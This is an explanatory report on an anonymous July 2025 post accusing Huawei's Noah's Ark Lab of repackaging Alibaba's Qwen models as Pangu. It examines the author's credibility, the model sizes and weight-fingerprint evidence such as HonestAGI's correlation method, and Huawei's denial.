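# The anonymous July 2025 post accusing Huawei of repackaging other companies' AI models as Pangu

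## What the post is, and how far its author can be trusted

*盘古之殇* ("The Tragedy of Pangu") is an anonymous essay that its author posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and dated to the early hours of 6 July 2025. The author claims to work on Pangu, Huawei's AI models, and accuses Huawei's small model lab of taking models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, training them further and presenting them as Huawei's own. The essay also describes exhausting work, credit that went to the wrong people, and the loss of good engineers.

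### Pangu, Qwen and Ascend

Huawei launched Pangu in 2021 as a series of models for language, computer vision and scientific computing, according to zhangxinyue's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), a report for the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Its customers are mostly organisations, and Huawei Cloud counts 400 uses in more than 30 industries, including government, finance and healthcare. Noah's Ark Lab, a research laboratory founded in 2012, develops the language models. Wang Yunhe replaced Yao Jun as its director in March 2025, according to Tech Edition's *Huawei defends AI model amid claims of using third-party code* (2025). Wang, the main target of the accusations, had previously run the small model lab and was in charge of the whole laboratory by the time the post appeared in July 2025.

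Qwen is the rival family of AI models from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Profit's *Huawei denies claims that its Pangu Pro Moe model copied Alibaba's Qwen 2.5* associates it with consumer products such as chatbots. Alibaba lets anyone download the weights of many Qwen models. Weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that make up a model. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, also releases its models' weights.

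Ascend is Huawei's own line of AI chips. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier, and The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* explains that China looks to Ascend as a way around those limits. But a chip maker has to convince customers that they can train large models on its hardware, and the obvious way to do that is to train one itself. Wang made much the same point in *对谈华为前大模型负责人王云鹤* (2026), an interview with the Chinese business outlet LatePost, carried by the portal 网易 (NetEase). He said that selling computing power is an ecosystem business, and that people in the industry took Pangu's weaknesses as proof that Ascend did not work. He thinks that inference is wrong, since data, people and organisation matter too. A Pangu model that started from Alibaba's weights would be much weaker evidence that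 Ascend works, because most of the model's learning would have happened on someone else's machines.

To train a model from scratch, engineers set its weights to random numbers and then feed it text. The model predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. For a large model, this cycle repeats over trillions of pieces. Continued training uses the same procedure but starts from the finished weights of an existing model, which engineers can first enlarge, for instance by adding layers. With or without enlargement, the resulting model keeps much of what the original gained from training, and it usually reaches a given quality with far less data and computing than training from scratch would require.

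The complaint is about whose weights the small model lab started from and what it told people afterwards. The author calls this 套壳 ("putting a shell on", or repackaging). Starting from an existing model is not disreputable in itself, and by the author's own account, nearly all the Pangu models before the third generation came from continuing and rebuilding earlier ones.

A company can lawfully build on a competitor's weights if they were released under an open licence, which lets others copy and alter a model, usually on conditions. As zhangxinyue notes, a developer who publishes a model keeps the rights to it, and anyone who builds on it must credit the source and follow the terms. But a company could meet every term of a licence and still mislead its customers, or its own managers, by calling the result original. The industry treats that as a separate offence. As an example, zhangxinyue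 mentions the embarrassment over Llama3-V, a model from Stanford that turned out to be a repackaged MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The program files that define and run a model are separate from its weights, so a developer can copy the files, including their copyright notices, without using any of the weights.

### From the open release to the post

On 30 June 2025 Huawei announced the open release of a Pangu model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, the 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE, and software for running such models on Ascend chips. The weights of Pangu Pro MoE were available immediately, so outsiders could examine them, while the smaller model was to follow, according to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*. On 4 July an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub arguing that Pangu Pro MoE resembled Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B too closely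 for coincidence.

Noah's Ark Lab denied this on the messaging platform WeChat on Saturday, 5 July. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei's AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) called the public rebuttal an unusual step for a secretive laboratory. The anonymous author signed off in Shenzhen a few hours later, early on Sunday. At 15:46 that afternoon, a member of a Chinese web-hosting forum began pasting the text in *盘古之殇*, with a link to the GitHub account hw-whistleblower (2025). The forum copy blanks out a few words and omits the closing lines, but its accusations are worded the same as in the later GitHub copy, so the author did not sharpen or soften them once the press took notice.

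Huawei issued its denial the day before the post appeared. If anything, the post's author was responding to the denial, since he or she writes of disgust at watching colleagues sit through meetings on how to handle the publicity and "respond" to HonestAGI. The laboratory's statement concerned only Pangu Pro MoE, which it said was not built by further training of another company's model, according to the Reuters report *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (The Star, 2025). Huawei had therefore already denied one of the author's three main accusations, but it had not addressed the other two, which concern an unreleased model with 135 billion parameters and a later one with 718 billion.

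Readers of the news could easily miss that Huawei's denial came before the post. The headline of Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* puts the denial after the whistleblower, although the article itself dates the post a day after Huawei's statement. Tech Edition introduces the denial as a response to "whistleblowers", and dates both the HonestAGI analysis and the denial a day later than Reuters and TMTPost do. Almost a year later, *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, names the post and then says Huawei issued its clarification "afterwards" (随后). DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* gives the correct order.

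### Signs of an insider

The essay opens with five numbered items that the author offers as proof of working there. The author names the current and former directors of Noah's Ark Lab and several of its group heads, along with the nicknames staff use for them. The author also describes an internal organisation with a military name, 四野 (the "Fourth Field Army"), divided into numbered columns, in which the core language model team is the fourth column and Wang's small model lab is the sixteenth. The items describe in detail the Suzhou site where teams from other cities gathered for weeks at a time, including its European-style buildings, the slope at the gate, a move of desks from one block to another, and a Saturday when crayfish were served at afternoon tea. The author also gives an early code name for the model, 盘古智子 (Pangu Zhizi), and recalls that staff at first had to apply to use it on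 an internal web page, and that open testing later began on WeLink, Huawei's workplace app.

Other sources support some of this. News outlets reported the change of director from Yao to Wang. The author calls Wang a former head of the algorithm application department, and 凤凰网's *华为多名AI人才离职创业！90后 "盘古少帅" 新公司估值达1亿美元* (2026) also lists him in that role. In the LatePost interview, Wang recalled that his group had worked on AI applications before it turned to small models, and that he had pushed for open testing of Pangu inside the company.

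The most telling match concerns the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a language model reads. An efficient tokenizer puts common words or phrases into a single unit. The author writes that early Pangu models used a separate unit for every Chinese character, digit, symbol and space, which wasted computing power. Thirteen months later Wang confirmed the point about Chinese characters, calling the design defensible in theory but too idealistic. The post attacks Wang, so he had no reason to help its author.

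That is decent evidence that the author worked on Pangu or had close contact with people who did, but not evidence about where any weights came from. Someone who knows which gate has the slope could still be mistaken, or dishonest, about a model that another team trained.

The author claims to belong to the fourth column and accuses another team, the sixteenth. The post's description of the fourth column's own work reads like a participant's account, with details such as nights spent watching a training run. The author was outside the small model lab but close to it, since the author's team received some of the lab's models and lost data and code to it. The two groups also competed for computing power and recognition. The author openly resents the other side and writes of wanting to hurt it even if the author suffered badly for it. This rivalry gives the author reason to believe the worst,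 but may also have put him or her in the best position to notice wrongdoing.

In the author's favour, the post includes admissions that reflect badly on the author or weaken the case against Huawei. The author admits to signing some of Pangu's technical reports, calls this a lifelong stain, and blames a lack of courage for not refusing. The post also concedes that HonestAGI's analysis may not have been strong enough, which a writer who only wanted to add to the criticism would probably have left out. However, an anonymous author doesn't risk their reputation if the claims are wrong, and the post's oath on "life, character and honour" carries little weight while nobody knows who swore it.

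### What the author concedes

The author is fairly open about the limits of the account. Part of it comes from colleagues rather than direct observation. The author does not claim to have the skill or opportunity for a thorough technical analysis, and attaches no internal records for fear that Huawei's information security staff would trace them. The author swears that everything is true, but adds "at least within my limited knowledge". Instead of providing documents, the author asks former colleagues, and staff in the product divisions that used the models, to compare the details with their own memories.

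The essay marks only some of its hearsay. The author says he or she heard from colleagues that the small model lab tried to remove traces of Qwen from one model, uses 据说 ("it is said") to report that managers blocked a formal complaint, and writes that two senior figures "possibly" knew. But the central claim about the 135-billion-parameter model rests on an "internal analysis", and the author does not explain who carried it out, or whether he or she saw the results or only heard of them. Other statements, such as the name of a folder from which a training job loaded its weights, have no stated source. They may be first-hand, but readers cannot tell, so they have to judge each accusation separately.

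The author may have included no documents because a Huawei employee who published internal files would risk dismissal and perhaps prosecution. Still, without documents, outsiders can check almost none of the post's details about models Huawei never released. Huawei could quickly check many of the details against its own records.

### The safety notes and issue 317

Near the end, the author predicts that "certain people" will want to find whoever wrote the essay, fears for the safety of his or her family, and promises to report each day that all is well. Four undated notes follow in the GitHub copy. In the first, the author is safe for now but believes that the company is investigating and collecting lists of names, though no one has corroborated this. The author also adds details about the 135-billion-parameter model and about who was listed as an author on Pangu's reports. In the third,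 the author insists that the fourth column did train very large models from scratch on Ascend, so customers can trust the chips. The author plainly objects to the small model lab and the managers who tolerated it, not to Huawei's hardware. In the fourth, a single line, the author reports being safe and plans to write less often so as not to bother people, so later silence is no sign that anything happened.

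The second note asks readers to support "comrades" who dared to tell the truth, and links to issue 317 in the same repository. A GitHub issue is a public discussion thread, which anyone with an account can usually open or comment on under any name. Support there corroborates the post only if the people giving it can show that they worked at Huawei and saw what they describe.

The full text, including its notes, also appears in an open pull request that would delete all 93 lines of it and a PDF version. A pull request is a proposal to change a repository's files. Outsiders can submit one, and "open" means that nobody has accepted it. Neither this request nor the deletion mentioned in several news reports, which concerned HonestAGI's repository, is a retraction by the author.

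### What the press and the companies did with it

No news organisation has publicly confirmed that the author worked at Huawei. Inside Telecom reported that Huawei declined to comment on the post and that the author did not answer questions from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba. Inside Telecom calls the author a "purported" employee, and Tech Edition uses "someone claiming to be" one. The Reuters report of 7 July covered HonestAGI's analysis and the laboratory's denial. Liang and Li's headline, *Whistleblower exposes Huawei's PanGu AI model copycat scandal*, is less careful and presents the accusation as fact. LatePost was also less careful in 2026, when it described the author as a self-proclaimed former employee, although the author claims in the post to be a current employee about to resign.

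Huawei's refusal to comment is its only known official reaction to the post itself. Alibaba had not commented on the wider dispute by 7 July 2025, according to zhangxinyue, and no later statement from it about the post is known. Huawei has continued the Pangu series. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that the company published the training code for a newer model in September 2026, but that code cannot show where the weights of earlier models came from.

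Wang left Huawei in March 2026 and founded a startup. According to an item that a technology news site uploaded to 凤凰网, he replied on Huawei's intranet during the dispute that Pangu was not built entirely from zero, but that its open-source components came lawfully from public sources. If he wrote that, it is the closest thing to an answer from the accused. But the item gives no quotation or date and does not mention the post, and "components" could simply mean code, which Huawei had already acknowledged using. His investors, who had money at stake, told LatePost that they had looked into the matter carefully and found no problem with him. LatePost does not report what they examined.

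## The accusation about the 135B V2 model

The author's first accusation concerns 135B V2, a second-generation Pangu model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei never released to the public. According to the post, the small model lab built it from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B and told the rest of Huawei that it came from an older Pangu model. Before making this accusation, the author describes a series of failures on the core language model team, which may explain why managers welcomed a sudden success without asking many questions.

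### The models before V2

At first the team had very little computing power and trained on Ascend 910A chips, which then supported only the 16-bit number format fp16. Fp16 covers a narrower range than the alternative, bf16, so numbers overflow or vanish more easily and training is less stable. In 2023 the team worked mainly on a 38B (38-billion-parameter) mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, and then on a dense 71B model, which uses all of them. Global Times (2023) listed both sizes when Huawei launched Pangu 3.0 that July, so the author has them right, but any outsider could have looked them up. The team then enlarged the 71B model into the first 135B.

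Enlarging old models was normal at Noah's Ark Lab. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes extending the weights of an earlier dense model, PanGu-α, into a sparse model with 1.085 trillion parameters, then training it on 329 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 512 Ascend chips. A manager who later heard that colleagues had reworked an old Pangu model with a few hundred billion tokens would have recognised the method.

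The 71B and the first 135B shared Pangu's wasteful early tokenizer. Yao Jun, then the laboratory's director, suspected that it was limiting the models' performance, and the author concedes that he was right. The small model lab had trained its own vocabulary and had tried changing a model's tokenizer before, so Yao decided to make the change in both models, and the team combined the two tokenizers. This is risky because a model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and the rest of the model has learned to work with those rows. New tokens need new rows, which the model has to learn.

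The swap failed on the 71B model but eventually worked on the 135B, after the team chose the starting values of the new rows more carefully and trained on at least another trillion tokens. The 135B did not improve, however, and the team later found an even more serious bug in the stitched vocabulary.

A 230B dense model that the team trained from scratch also failed, for "various reasons" that the author does not list. However, *Huawei launches Pangu large model 5.0 at HDC 2024* (Gabriella, 2024) reports that Huawei launched Pangu 5.0 in June 2024, and Huawei Central lists 135B and 230B versions in its "U series". The launch does not refute the author, because the announced 230B may have been a different model, or the failed one may have finished training with disappointing results. It's still odd that Huawei announced a model of the same size as the one that failed.

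The team had more success with its mid-sized model. When it noticed that the 38B MoE was not delivering the benefit expected of an MoE, it removed the extra weights to recover the 13B dense model inside. It then updated the architecture, switched to the vocabulary of the small model lab's own 7B model, and enlarged the result into a dense 38B model. This was Pangu's main mid-range model for several months, and the author calls it fairly competitive for a time.

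The large model did not recover in the same way. Alibaba and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had meanwhile worked out how to train good models on GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells. The 135B model had an outdated architecture and had been damaged by the tokenizer swap, and it remained far behind Qwen even after further training.

### A gain of ten points

The author writes that the small model lab then presented a new 135B. The lab said that it had inherited the old model's weights, adapted them, and trained on just a few hundred billion tokens, and that this raised scores by about ten points on average. That is very little training for a model of this size. *Pangu Ultra* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's report on its third-generation 135B, describes training on 13.2 trillion tokens, and 300 billion would be about 2% of that.

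Ten points is also a lot. When Qwen announced the 110B model, it published scores on ten tests, and the model averaged about six points higher than its 72B predecessor. Qwen attributed the improvement to size, since it had not changed its training methods much. The small model lab reported a bigger gain with no increase in size. But a weak model has more room to improve, and brief training on well-chosen data, especially practice questions similar to the tests, can raise its scores. The author does not name the tests or give any scores, so the jump is little more than a reason for suspicion.

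The author thinks managers who did not understand the technology assumed that the lab had found some algorithmic innovation. The lab had published a candidate for such an innovation. *PanGu-π* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed two changes to the standard architecture. Each layer of that architecture has an attention block, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. As text passes through many layers, the internal representations of different tokens tend to become more alike, a problem the paper calls feature collapse.

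One change, the series activation function, replaces the simple curve in the feed-forward block with a sum of several curves, each with its own learned scale and shift. The other, the augmented shortcut, adds a small path that bypasses the attention block and compresses each token's representation before expanding it again. In tests on a 1B model, the two changes together raised the score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, from 35.0 to 37.9. If they work about as well in large models, they would account for only a small part of a ten-point gain.

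The author says the lab started from Qwen 1.5 110B, then added layers, widened the feed-forward blocks and inserted some of the PanGu-π mechanisms to reach roughly 135 billion parameters. Engineers can make such additions without disrupting the original model by setting the output weights of each new layer or feed-forward unit to zero. The enlarged model then behaves exactly like the old one at first, and further training puts the new parts to use. The author doesn't explain how the lab made its additions.

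### The three technical clues

According to the author, the old 135B had 107 layers, V2 had only 82, and other settings differed too. If true, this counts against the lab's story, because someone adapting an existing model would not usually remove 25 layers and then widen the rest to return to the same size. It is possible, though. In their own paper, Wang and colleagues compare PanGu-π with Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, which its developers cut down from a 7B model and then retrained. The layer count also doesn't link V2 to Qwen in particular, since Qwen 1.5 110B and Meta's Llama 3 70B both have 80 layers.

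The author's most serious claim is that many of V2's weights had almost the same distribution as Qwen's, which presumably means that the values in corresponding parts of the two models had nearly the same spread. Weight fingerprints are based on such patterns, and a close match across many layers would be strong evidence of copying if unrelated models did not match as closely. The author gives no figures and does not compare V2 with unrelated models. A direct comparison of individual weights would be more convincing. If V2 was built from Qwen, many of its weights would probably remain close to Qwen's after a few hundred billion tokens of further training, while models that started from different random numbers would show no such agreement.

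The third clue is that the classes in V2's code still carried the name Qwen. A class is a named section of a program, here the one that defines the model's structure. The configuration file that Qwen published for the 110B names its class "Qwen2ForCausalLM", which fits the claim, but the file is public, so anyone could have known the name. Leftover names would prove that the lab used Qwen's code, but not Qwen's weights. The lab would still have had to explain why a model descended from Pangu ran on a competitor's code.

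All three clues depend on the unexplained internal analysis, and only the match in weights could show by itself that V2 came from Qwen.

### Whether the sizes add up

Qwen's configuration file makes it possible to test one part of the story. The model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning it carries 8,192 values for each token. In each layer, the attention block has two matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 and two of 8,192 × 1,024, or about 0.151 billion weights. The feed-forward block has three matrices of 8,192 × 49,152, or about 1.208 billion. The 80 layers together hold 108.7 billion weights. The input and output tables, which each cover 152,064 tokens, add 2.5 billion, bringing the total to 111.2 billion, close to the size in the model's name.

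Two more layers bring this to only 113.9 billion. The remaining 21 billion would have to come almost entirely from wider feed-forward blocks, since augmented shortcuts of the size Wang and colleagues recommend would add only about 0.3 billion and their activation function adds almost nothing. If *f* is the new feed-forward width, then, in billions of weights:

$$82 \times \left(0.151 + \frac{3 \times 8192 \times f}{10^9}\right) + 2.49 = 135$$

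This gives *f* ≈ 59,600, about 21% wider than Qwen's 49,152.

| Model | Layers | Width | Feed-forward width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 80 | 8,192 | 49,152 | 111B |
| First Pangu 135B, according to the post | 107 | not given | not given | 135B |
| V2, if the post is right | 82 | 8,192 (assumed) | about 59,600 (calculated) | 135B |
| Pangu Ultra | 94 | 12,288 | 28,672 | 135B |

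An increase of a fifth is modest and practical, so the author's recipe could have produced a 135B model with 82 layers. This doesn't prove that anyone followed it, because someone who invented the story could have done the same calculation, and many other combinations of width and depth also reach 135 billion. Anyone with access to V2 could check whether it has a width of 8,192 and feed-forward blocks near 59,600, an unusual shape that would fit the accusation well.

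The timing is also possible. Qwen uploaded the weights to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 25 April 2024, so work on V2 could not have started from the public copy before then. Huawei announced its Pangu 5.0 models, including a 135B, about eight weeks later. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so training a 135B model on 300 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. Around a thousand Ascend 910A chips running at half their rated speed could do that in three weeks. However, the author does not date V2, and the 135B that Huawei announced could equally have been the first one.

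### Who received V2

According to the post, V2 went to many teams that built products on Pangu, and even to customers outside Huawei. The author writes that many employees knew where the model came from, including some in the consumer devices and cloud divisions. Colleagues joked that Pangu should be renamed 千古 (Qiangu), which joins the first character of Qwen's Chinese name to the second character of Pangu's. Some wanted to report the matter internally, but the author heard that managers stopped them.

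If customers did receive V2 as an original Huawei model, the accusation would raise questions about licensing and contracts as well as credit between rival teams. Alibaba released its 110B model under the Tongyi Qianwen licence. Whether Huawei broke that licence would depend on what V2 contained and what Huawei told customers about it. The author does not discuss the licence or any contract.

In a note added after the original post, the author says that the small model lab collected commendations and bonuses for V2 and then lost interest in supporting it. According to the note, the lab handed maintenance to the core language model team, which had supplied an old Pangu model and got back a modified Qwen.

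The handover would have given the author's team a copy of V2. Qwen's weights were already public, so engineers on the team could have compared the two models directly. This makes the internal analysis easier to believe, though the author does not say whether it came before or after the handover. The handover also meant that the team went on supporting a model that some of its members believed to be a fake, and the author complains that this dragged them into the affair.

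No weights or code from V2 are known to be public, and no customer is known to have described receiving the model. Huawei's later open releases do not supply them either. Huang (2026), in *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了*, a report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, gives the sizes of the openPangu 2.0 models as 505B and 92B, neither of which is V2's size. Only Huawei can therefore test the accusation, apart from any customer who received the weights themselves rather than online access to the model.

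### Pangu Ultra

The author presents the third-generation 135B model as honestly trained, unlike V2. The core team had so little confidence at first that it began with a 13B model, which turned out well enough to enlarge into a third 38B. The team then trained 135B V3 from scratch, and Huawei announced it as Pangu Ultra. The small model lab contributed the tokenizer, which managers chose after a contest with the core team's version produced no clear winner. The author says the lab had no other part in the hard work. Yin and colleagues' report nevertheless lists Wang Yunhe among its core contributors.

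The report supports the claim that Pangu Ultra started from random weights. It describes how the team set those weights and compares the method with older ones after 102 billion tokens of training. At that stage, the better version scored 50.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the finished base model scored 85.4%. Qwen 1.5 110B scores 80.4%, so a model built on it would probably not have scored so low early in training. Pangu Ultra's feed-forward blocks are also much narrower than Qwen's, so nobody could have produced them by widening Qwen's. All these figures come from Huawei, which offered the model to commercial customers and did not publish its weights with the report.

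Some of the report's test results are questionable. Pangu Ultra scores 99.0 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 89.2 for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B. On DROP, a reading test, it scores only 61.0 against Llama's 86.0. Such uneven results could mean that the training data included material resembling some of the tests. That would make the model less impressive, but it would not be evidence about where its weights came from.

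The author writes proudly of a training run with no loss spikes, which the report also highlights. The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and a spike is a sudden jump in it that can do lasting damage. The report credits the smooth run to the starting weights and to a technique called depth-scaled sandwich normalisation. This technique rescales the signal before and after every attention and feed-forward block, and makes each block's initial contribution smaller in models with more layers. With 94 layers, the starting factors are about 0.03 for attention and 0.04 for the feed-forward blocks, so no single block can disturb the signal much early on. In a trial with a 13B model, a conventional design produced large spikes, while the new one ran smoothly.

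The author says, though the report does not, that the team repeatedly stopped the run when the gradients, the values used to adjust each weight, became abnormal, then restarted from an earlier saved copy. Both accounts can be true, because engineers who step in early enough can prevent a spike, and a published curve may omit the stretches they discarded. But if the author is right, the curve was smooth partly because people watched the run at night, and the report gives the architecture too much of the credit.

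## The accusations about Pangu Pro MoE and the 718B model

Unlike with V2, outsiders can compare the weights of Pangu Pro MoE with those of the model it allegedly came from. The post's author claims that the small model lab built Pangu Pro MoE by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, while the core language model team was training its own 224B MoE model. Inside Huawei, the lab supposedly said it had enlarged its own 7B model. The author adds that even this account would contradict what Huawei published.

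The author recalls that after only a few days of training, the model matched 38B V3, the core team's mid-sized model, in internal tests. Staff at another laboratory, who had to adapt the model to Huawei's systems, allegedly knew where it came from. According to the post, the lab developing the model then trained it for much longer, partly to hide its origin. The author thinks this used enough computing power to train a comparable model from scratch.

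### What Huawei published about the model

In an MoE model, each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Engineers can turn a dense model such as Qwen 2.5 14B into an MoE model through upcycling, which means keeping its attention blocks, filling the experts with copies or pieces of its feed-forward blocks, and training the result further.

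Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes training on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. The pre-training section doesn't mention starting from an earlier model or explain how the team set the initial weights, though Huawei's report on Pangu Ultra explains its initialization in detail. Most readers would take this to mean training from scratch, so the post's author has a point that an enlarged 7B model would not match that description either.

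The 13 trillion training tokens don't refute the accusation. Pangu Ultra was trained on about as many, which is consistent with the author's remark that the lab used enough computing to train a new model. But this makes the motive less obvious, since copying would have saved little computing. The lab may have wanted quick results to show managers, and a borrowed model would have provided them.

The claim about the first few days could therefore be important. Each chip is rated at 256 trillion calculations per second. At 40% of that speed, 4,000 chips would process roughly 0.36 trillion tokens a day, so they could process one or two trillion in a few days. A new model with much better data might catch up with an older one in that time, but a model with borrowed weights would score well almost from the start. The author gives no early test scores, but Huawei could answer the claim by publishing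 them.

Huawei's team writes that it chose the model's dimensions by simulation. It considered widths from 4,096 to 8,192, 40 to 64 layers, and 32 to 64 query heads (parallel units within each attention block), then picked the candidate that ran best on two Ascend products. The chosen design has 48 layers, a width of 5,120, 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Qwen 2.5 14B has the same four numbers. Reusing Qwen's attention weights unchanged would require this match, but the numbers are not unusual. Meta's Llama 2 13B also has a width of 5,120 and 40 heads.

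The feed-forward blocks match less closely. Qwen's are 13,824 units wide and each Pangu expert is 1,344 wide, so dividing a Qwen block into ten experts would leave 384 units over. Engineers couldn't have made the experts just by cutting Qwen's blocks into equal slices, though they could have selected or repeated units. The vocabularies also differ. Pangu's has 153,376 tokens and comes from Huawei's own tokenizer.

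### The HonestAGI fingerprint

HonestAGI's analysis appears in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The method uses the query, key, value and output matrices in each attention block. The query and key matrices help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them.

For each matrix type, the method computes the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. Pangu Pro MoE has 48 layers, so this produces a sequence of 48 numbers. The method then rescales the sequence to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that only its shape across the layers remains. Finally, it correlates this shape with that of another model:

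$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} z_l^{A}\, z_l^{B}$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, and *z* is the rescaled value for layer *l* in models A and B. A result of 1 means the two curves have the same shape, and 0 means no linear relationship. If the models differ in depth, the method first stretches the shorter sequence to the length of the longer one.

Yoon and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.927 between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B also showed similar patterns.

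They checked the method on models with a known history. The curves of Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B were nearly identical to those of the Llama model it came from. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a dense 1.8B model, also stayed close to its source. The Qwen model is the nearest parallel to what the post's author alleges, but it is a single case and far smaller than Pangu Pro MoE.

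### How much a score of 0.927 proves

The method reduces each matrix, with millions of weights, to one number. A curve of 48 such numbers is weaker evidence than 48 independent measurements would be, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Similar architectures and training recipes could make the weights of two unrelated models spread out more in later layers, and that alone would make their curves correlate strongly.

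Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) provide the most useful evidence on this objection in *Who Built This Model?*, although they did not test Pangu. They applied HonestAGI's method to 27 pairs of models that came from different developers and shared no starting weights. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored at least as high as the Pangu-Qwen pair.

| Pair | Relationship | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
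| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B | disputed | 0.927 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B | unrelated | 0.492 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B | unrelated | 0.931 | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | unrelated | 0.952 | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | unrelated | 0.956 | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and its Instruct version | derived | 1.000 | Chen and colleagues |

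Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same depth, width and number of attention heads, so their high score supports the objection about architecture. Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B differ in depth and width but still score 0.931. The "usual" range of 0.3 to 0.7 therefore seems to depend heavily on which models HonestAGI chose.

Other evidence seems to favour the method. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) found it 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, a benchmark of known relationships between models. But in the tests by Chen and colleagues, every derived model scored at least 0.997 and no unrelated pair scored above 0.957. A cut-off between those values would separate the two groups perfectly and put Pangu's 0.927 among the unrelated pairs.

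HonestAGI could fairly reply that those derived models had received only light further training, while Pangu Pro MoE was trained on 13 trillion tokens. A heavily retrained copy might well score as low as 0.927. No one is known to have measured how far scores fall after that much training, so the score is consistent with both a retrained copy and two unrelated models. It was a good reason to examine the weights more closely, but it could not show whether Pangu Pro MoE was copied.

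There are also doubts about who wrote the paper. It lists six names, but their only affiliation is "Honest AGI Community" and the contact is an Outlook address, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for errors or to judge the writers' motives. These doubts matter less for the correlations, because anyone with both models' weights can recompute them with a short program.

### Huawei's denial

In its statement of 5 July 2025, Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had further trained another company's model. It said that it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Ascend hardware, that the architecture contained innovations, and that the model was the first of its kind and size designed for Ascend.

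Pangu Pro MoE's main innovation is what Huawei calls a mixture of grouped experts. An ordinary router may choose several experts on the same chip, which makes the other chips wait for that chip to finish. Pangu Pro MoE divides its 64 routed experts into eight groups, usually one per chip, and the router picks one expert from each group, so every chip gets the same amount of work. Qwen 2.5 14B differs in having no experts. But the grouping concerns how the model selects experts, and engineers could add it to a model whose attention weights came from elsewhere.

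The laboratory also had to explain why some of the released code files carried copyright notices naming Alibaba's Qwen team. It said that some basic components drew on other developers' open-source code, and that it had followed the licences by clearly marking the copyright. The explanation is sensible, and a company trying to hide its use of Qwen would have had good reason to delete the notices. But the laboratory offered no measurements of its own to answer HonestAGI's comparison of the weights.

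The laboratory denied that Pangu Pro MoE was made by further training another company's model. This denial leaves open the possibility that it was developed from Huawei's own 7B, as the small model lab supposedly told colleagues.

### Later tests of the same pair

The post's author joked that Pangu Pro MoE would make an unusually good test case for anyone studying whether one model was derived from another, and at least two research groups have since used it that way.

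*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each layer's query matrix by its key matrix, and its value matrix by its output matrix. If someone alters both matrices in a pair so that the changes cancel out, the model behaves as before and the product stays the same. The method compares the products' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. It keeps hundreds of numbers per layer, compared with four in HonestAGI's method.

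The method, GhostSpec, was tested on 55 pairs with known answers and scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed matches and false ones. But the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best score on those same pairs, which inflates the score. When they compared Pangu Pro MoE with a range of open models, the closest were Qwen 2.5 14B and OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B. Similarity to Llama 2 13B and Yi 1.5 9B was negligible. A descendant of Qwen would show this pattern, but neither Llama 2 13B nor Yi 1.5 9B has the same dimensions as Pangu, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out an effect of architecture. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that "further evidence is needed".

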